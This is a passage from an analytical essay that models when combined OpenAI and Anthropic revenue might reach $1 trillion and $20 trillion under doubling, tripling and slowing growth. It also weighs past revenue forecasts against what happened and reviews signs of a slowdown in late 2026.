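where *n* is the number of doublings needed. The table assumes that the first doubling happens at the tripling pace, which takes 7.6 months. The second then takes 11 months, and the seventh takes more than five years. Revenue needs 2.9 doublings to reach $1 trillion and 7.3 to reach $20 trillion, so nearly all the delay comes after $1 trillion.

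This is why the slowing path reaches $1 trillion three months before steady doubling does, but reaches $20 trillion more than ten years after it. Someone who expects growth to slow can therefore, without contradiction, give an earlier date for $1 trillion than someone who expects steady doubling.

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not his conclusion that full automation of remote work is decades away, because any slowdown would lead there. That doesn't hold up well:

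| Fall in growth rate per doubling | $1 trillion | $20 trillion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sept 2028 | May 2031 | 2.7 years |
| 10% | Nov 2028 | spring 2033 | 4.5 years |
| 20% | early 2029 | early 2037 | 7.9 years |
| 30% | July 2029 | late 2044 | 15 years |
| 50% (linear growth) | early 2031 | 2122 | 91 years |

If the growth rate falls 10% with each doubling, revenue reaches $20 trillion in less than seven years. Even from Erdil's starting point in 2025, when $20 trillion was 7.6 doublings away and each doubling took about a year, the same 10% fall would have given about 11 years. His conclusion requires a substantial slowdown, and nobody knows how large the slowdown will be.

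Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies show that once revenue exceeds $50 million, growth rates fall by a third to a half each time it doubles. By that standard, Erdil's 30% is slightly optimistic for AI.

But OpenAI and Anthropic have not behaved like those companies so far. At the start of 2024, their combined revenue was $2.1 billion and growing 3.1-fold a year. From there, the 30% rule would have predicted about $18 billion for the end of October 2026 and wouldn't have reached $131 billion until 2034. Erdil drew his curve for the whole AI industry, not these two companies, so he never made this prediction. Still, their revenue doubled about six times in under three years with no overall fall in the growth rate, which is serious evidence against any rule that ties growth so tightly to size.

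You and Bye say it is natural to expect growth to fall from tripling to doubling, then to 50% a year, and then to the 20–30% of mature technology companies. They don't say how long each stage would last. If the first three last a year each and growth then stays at 25%, revenue reaches $1 trillion in June 2029 and $20 trillion in 2042. Those dates are close to those on Erdil's path, even though the two slowdowns have different shapes. The paths separate later because Erdil's growth rate keeps falling while this one stays at 25%. Revenue equals today's world output around 2050 on this path, compared with 2075 on Erdil's.

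You and Bye also point out that growth often comes as a series of S-curves, each with a surge and a plateau, so it may not slow smoothly. Revenue could stall for two years after the market for coding agents fills up, then triple again when AI can run large projects or do most office work. That would delay every date in the table by about the length of the stall, without spreading them further apart.

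### Where the slowing path leads

The last entries in the slowing column compare AI revenue in 2060 or 2075 with the size of today's economy. But if the world economy grows 3.1% a year and AI doesn't change that, it will be about 4.5 times its present size in 2075. On Erdil's path, AI revenue would peak at about 24% of world output late in the century and then decline as a share. So if growth slowed this way, AI revenue would never reach Kokotajlo's threshold of most of the world economy.

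It also would not meet the thresholds based on economic growth, which are not in the table because they depend on how much revenue rises in a year. With a value multiplier of 3, AI adds 7 percentage points to world growth at the end of 2029 if revenue triples each year, reaching $4.2 trillion, or in spring 2032 if revenue doubles each year, reaching $5.6 trillion. On the slowing path, AI never adds more than about 3 points in any year, so growth does not reach Nadella's benchmark of 10%, however large AI revenue eventually becomes.

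Erdil wouldn't extend his curve that far. He thinks that once AI has automated much of the economy, the extra output will pay for more chips and more automation, and growth will speed up dramatically. The slowdown he projects applies to the period before then. The calendar can't include the speed-up because its timing depends on what AI can do and how widely people use it, so the dates after about 2045 are much less meaningful than the earlier ones.

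### Compared with accounting differences

At a constant growth factor, a threshold ten times as high takes ln(10) / ln(growth factor) years longer to reach. That is 1.1 years at the 7.5-fold pace, 2.1 years with tripling and 3.3 years with doubling. On the slowing path, revenue takes 9.5 years to go from $1 trillion to $10 trillion and another 31 years to reach $100 trillion.

Whether companies book cloud sales gross or net affects the dates much less. Switching from the lowest net estimate of the combined run rate, $115 billion, to the gross figure of $150 billion moves every date by less than two months if revenue grows 7.5-fold a year, three months if it triples and four to five months if it doubles. These shifts are roughly a ninth of those caused by a tenfold change in the threshold.

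This error is larger on the slowing path, where starting from $115 billion instead of $150 billion delays reaching $1 trillion by seven months and $20 trillion by 2.7 years. How revenue is counted therefore matters to a forecaster who expects slow growth and a high threshold, though 2.7 years is still small compared with the uncertainty about the slowdown itself.

### How earlier revenue forecasts fared

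Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Most revenue forecasts were too low. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies were at $100 billion by July.

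Even *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered wildly aggressive, underestimated sales. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion by Todd's figure. Anthropic had passed $38 billion in the spring, four or five months ahead of the scenario.

Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he says is his only forecast that might prove overoptimistic. If the forecast covers the same two companies, their revenue would have to rise 72% between the end of October and the end of December to meet it. At October's pace, it would reach only about $153 billion. Todd notes that the result would still be within his confidence interval.

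These misses sound large in dollars but are small when measured in time. When revenue is tripling every year, an error of a factor of two shifts a date by less than eight months. The superforecasters were about half a year late on a short-horizon forecast, which is a tolerable error.

Longer-range forecasts have done worse or seem likely to do worse. Around May 2026, an HSBC analyst projected that Anthropic would have $241 billion of revenue in 2030, and the investment firm Coatue Management predicted $200 billion in 2031. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing at its fairly slow pace from August to October, it would pass $200 billion in November 2027. By the autumn, Goldman Sachs was projecting more than $600 billion for 2030, two and a half times the HSBC figure.

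Todd says his low forecasts, which were mostly about what AI could do, came from not knowing in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. He often guessed a value halfway between the faster trend and the old one, which was reasonable given that uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

All this is a good reason not to expect a slowdown merely because one usually happens, but it doesn't justify trusting extrapolation for another six years. The record covers only one boom, during which anyone who leaned toward higher numbers did well, so it doesn't show how these forecasters do when growth slows.

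### Signs of a slowdown in late 2026

The clearest sign is that OpenAI's run rate didn't grow between the end of September and the end of November. It was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. OpenAI had expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would now require 40% growth in December. Even the $60 billion that the AI Futures Project's forecasters projected by extending a straight line on a graph would require 20% growth that month.

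OpenAI's revenue grew very quickly just before the stall. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports a rise of nearly 50% in three months. Together with the $5.7 billion reported for the first quarter, this implies growth of less than 20% in the second. A forecaster who annualized each period would have got an annual growth factor of about 2 in the spring, 5 in the summer and 1 in the autumn. Another surge could easily follow two flat months.

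The reported reasons for the stall also concern OpenAI more than AI in general. Forlini says the report attributes it partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and describes growing competition from Google and Amazon. Google's latest model has been taking market share, according to data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. If some of OpenAI's customers switched to Google, their spending would still be part of the industry's revenue but would no longer be included in the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two-company total therefore becomes a worse guide to the industry as competitors catch up.

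A longer stall could do lasting damage, because sales and investment pay for the computing power for the next models. OpenAI has reportedly struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round and expects to spend $45 billion more this year than it takes in. But it has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source familiar with its finances, enough to last almost three years at that rate.

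Anthropic's figures are more mixed. By Ehsan's calculation, its run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, only 9% higher than two months earlier, and then rose 14% in October. Over a full year, the first pace would multiply the run rate by 1.7 and the second by 4.9. Mowshowitz attributes the weak third quarter largely to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', and also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's growth is consistent with that so far.

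Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. This is weak evidence because a company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, and no company can keep growing severalfold a year forever. The warning would be much more useful to forecasters if it included a date or a number, but the filing contains no forecast.

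Together, the two companies grew from about $121 billion to $131 billion in October, with all of the growth at Anthropic. At that rate, the total would grow by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which is between the doubling and tripling columns. Those columns seem the best guide to the next year or two, and in them the total reaches $1 trillion between September 2028 and October 2029. That range holds up fairly well even if one company runs into trouble. If OpenAI never grew again and Anthropic tripled every year, the total would still reach $1 trillion in January 2029.

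For the higher thresholds, forecasters need to know whether growth is settling at a steady rate or starting a long decline, and they will have to wait to find out:

| End of October | Doubling | Slowing | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $262 billion | $359 billion | $393 billion |
| 2028 | $524 billion | $694 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.0 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

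In October 2027, the slowing path will be 9% below steady tripling, a smaller gap than the one between gross and net booking. A year later, the gap will be too large for this accounting difference to explain. Until sometime in 2028, then, the revenue figures will fit both a forecast that AI revenue reaches $20 trillion in 2031 and a forecast that it does so in 2044.
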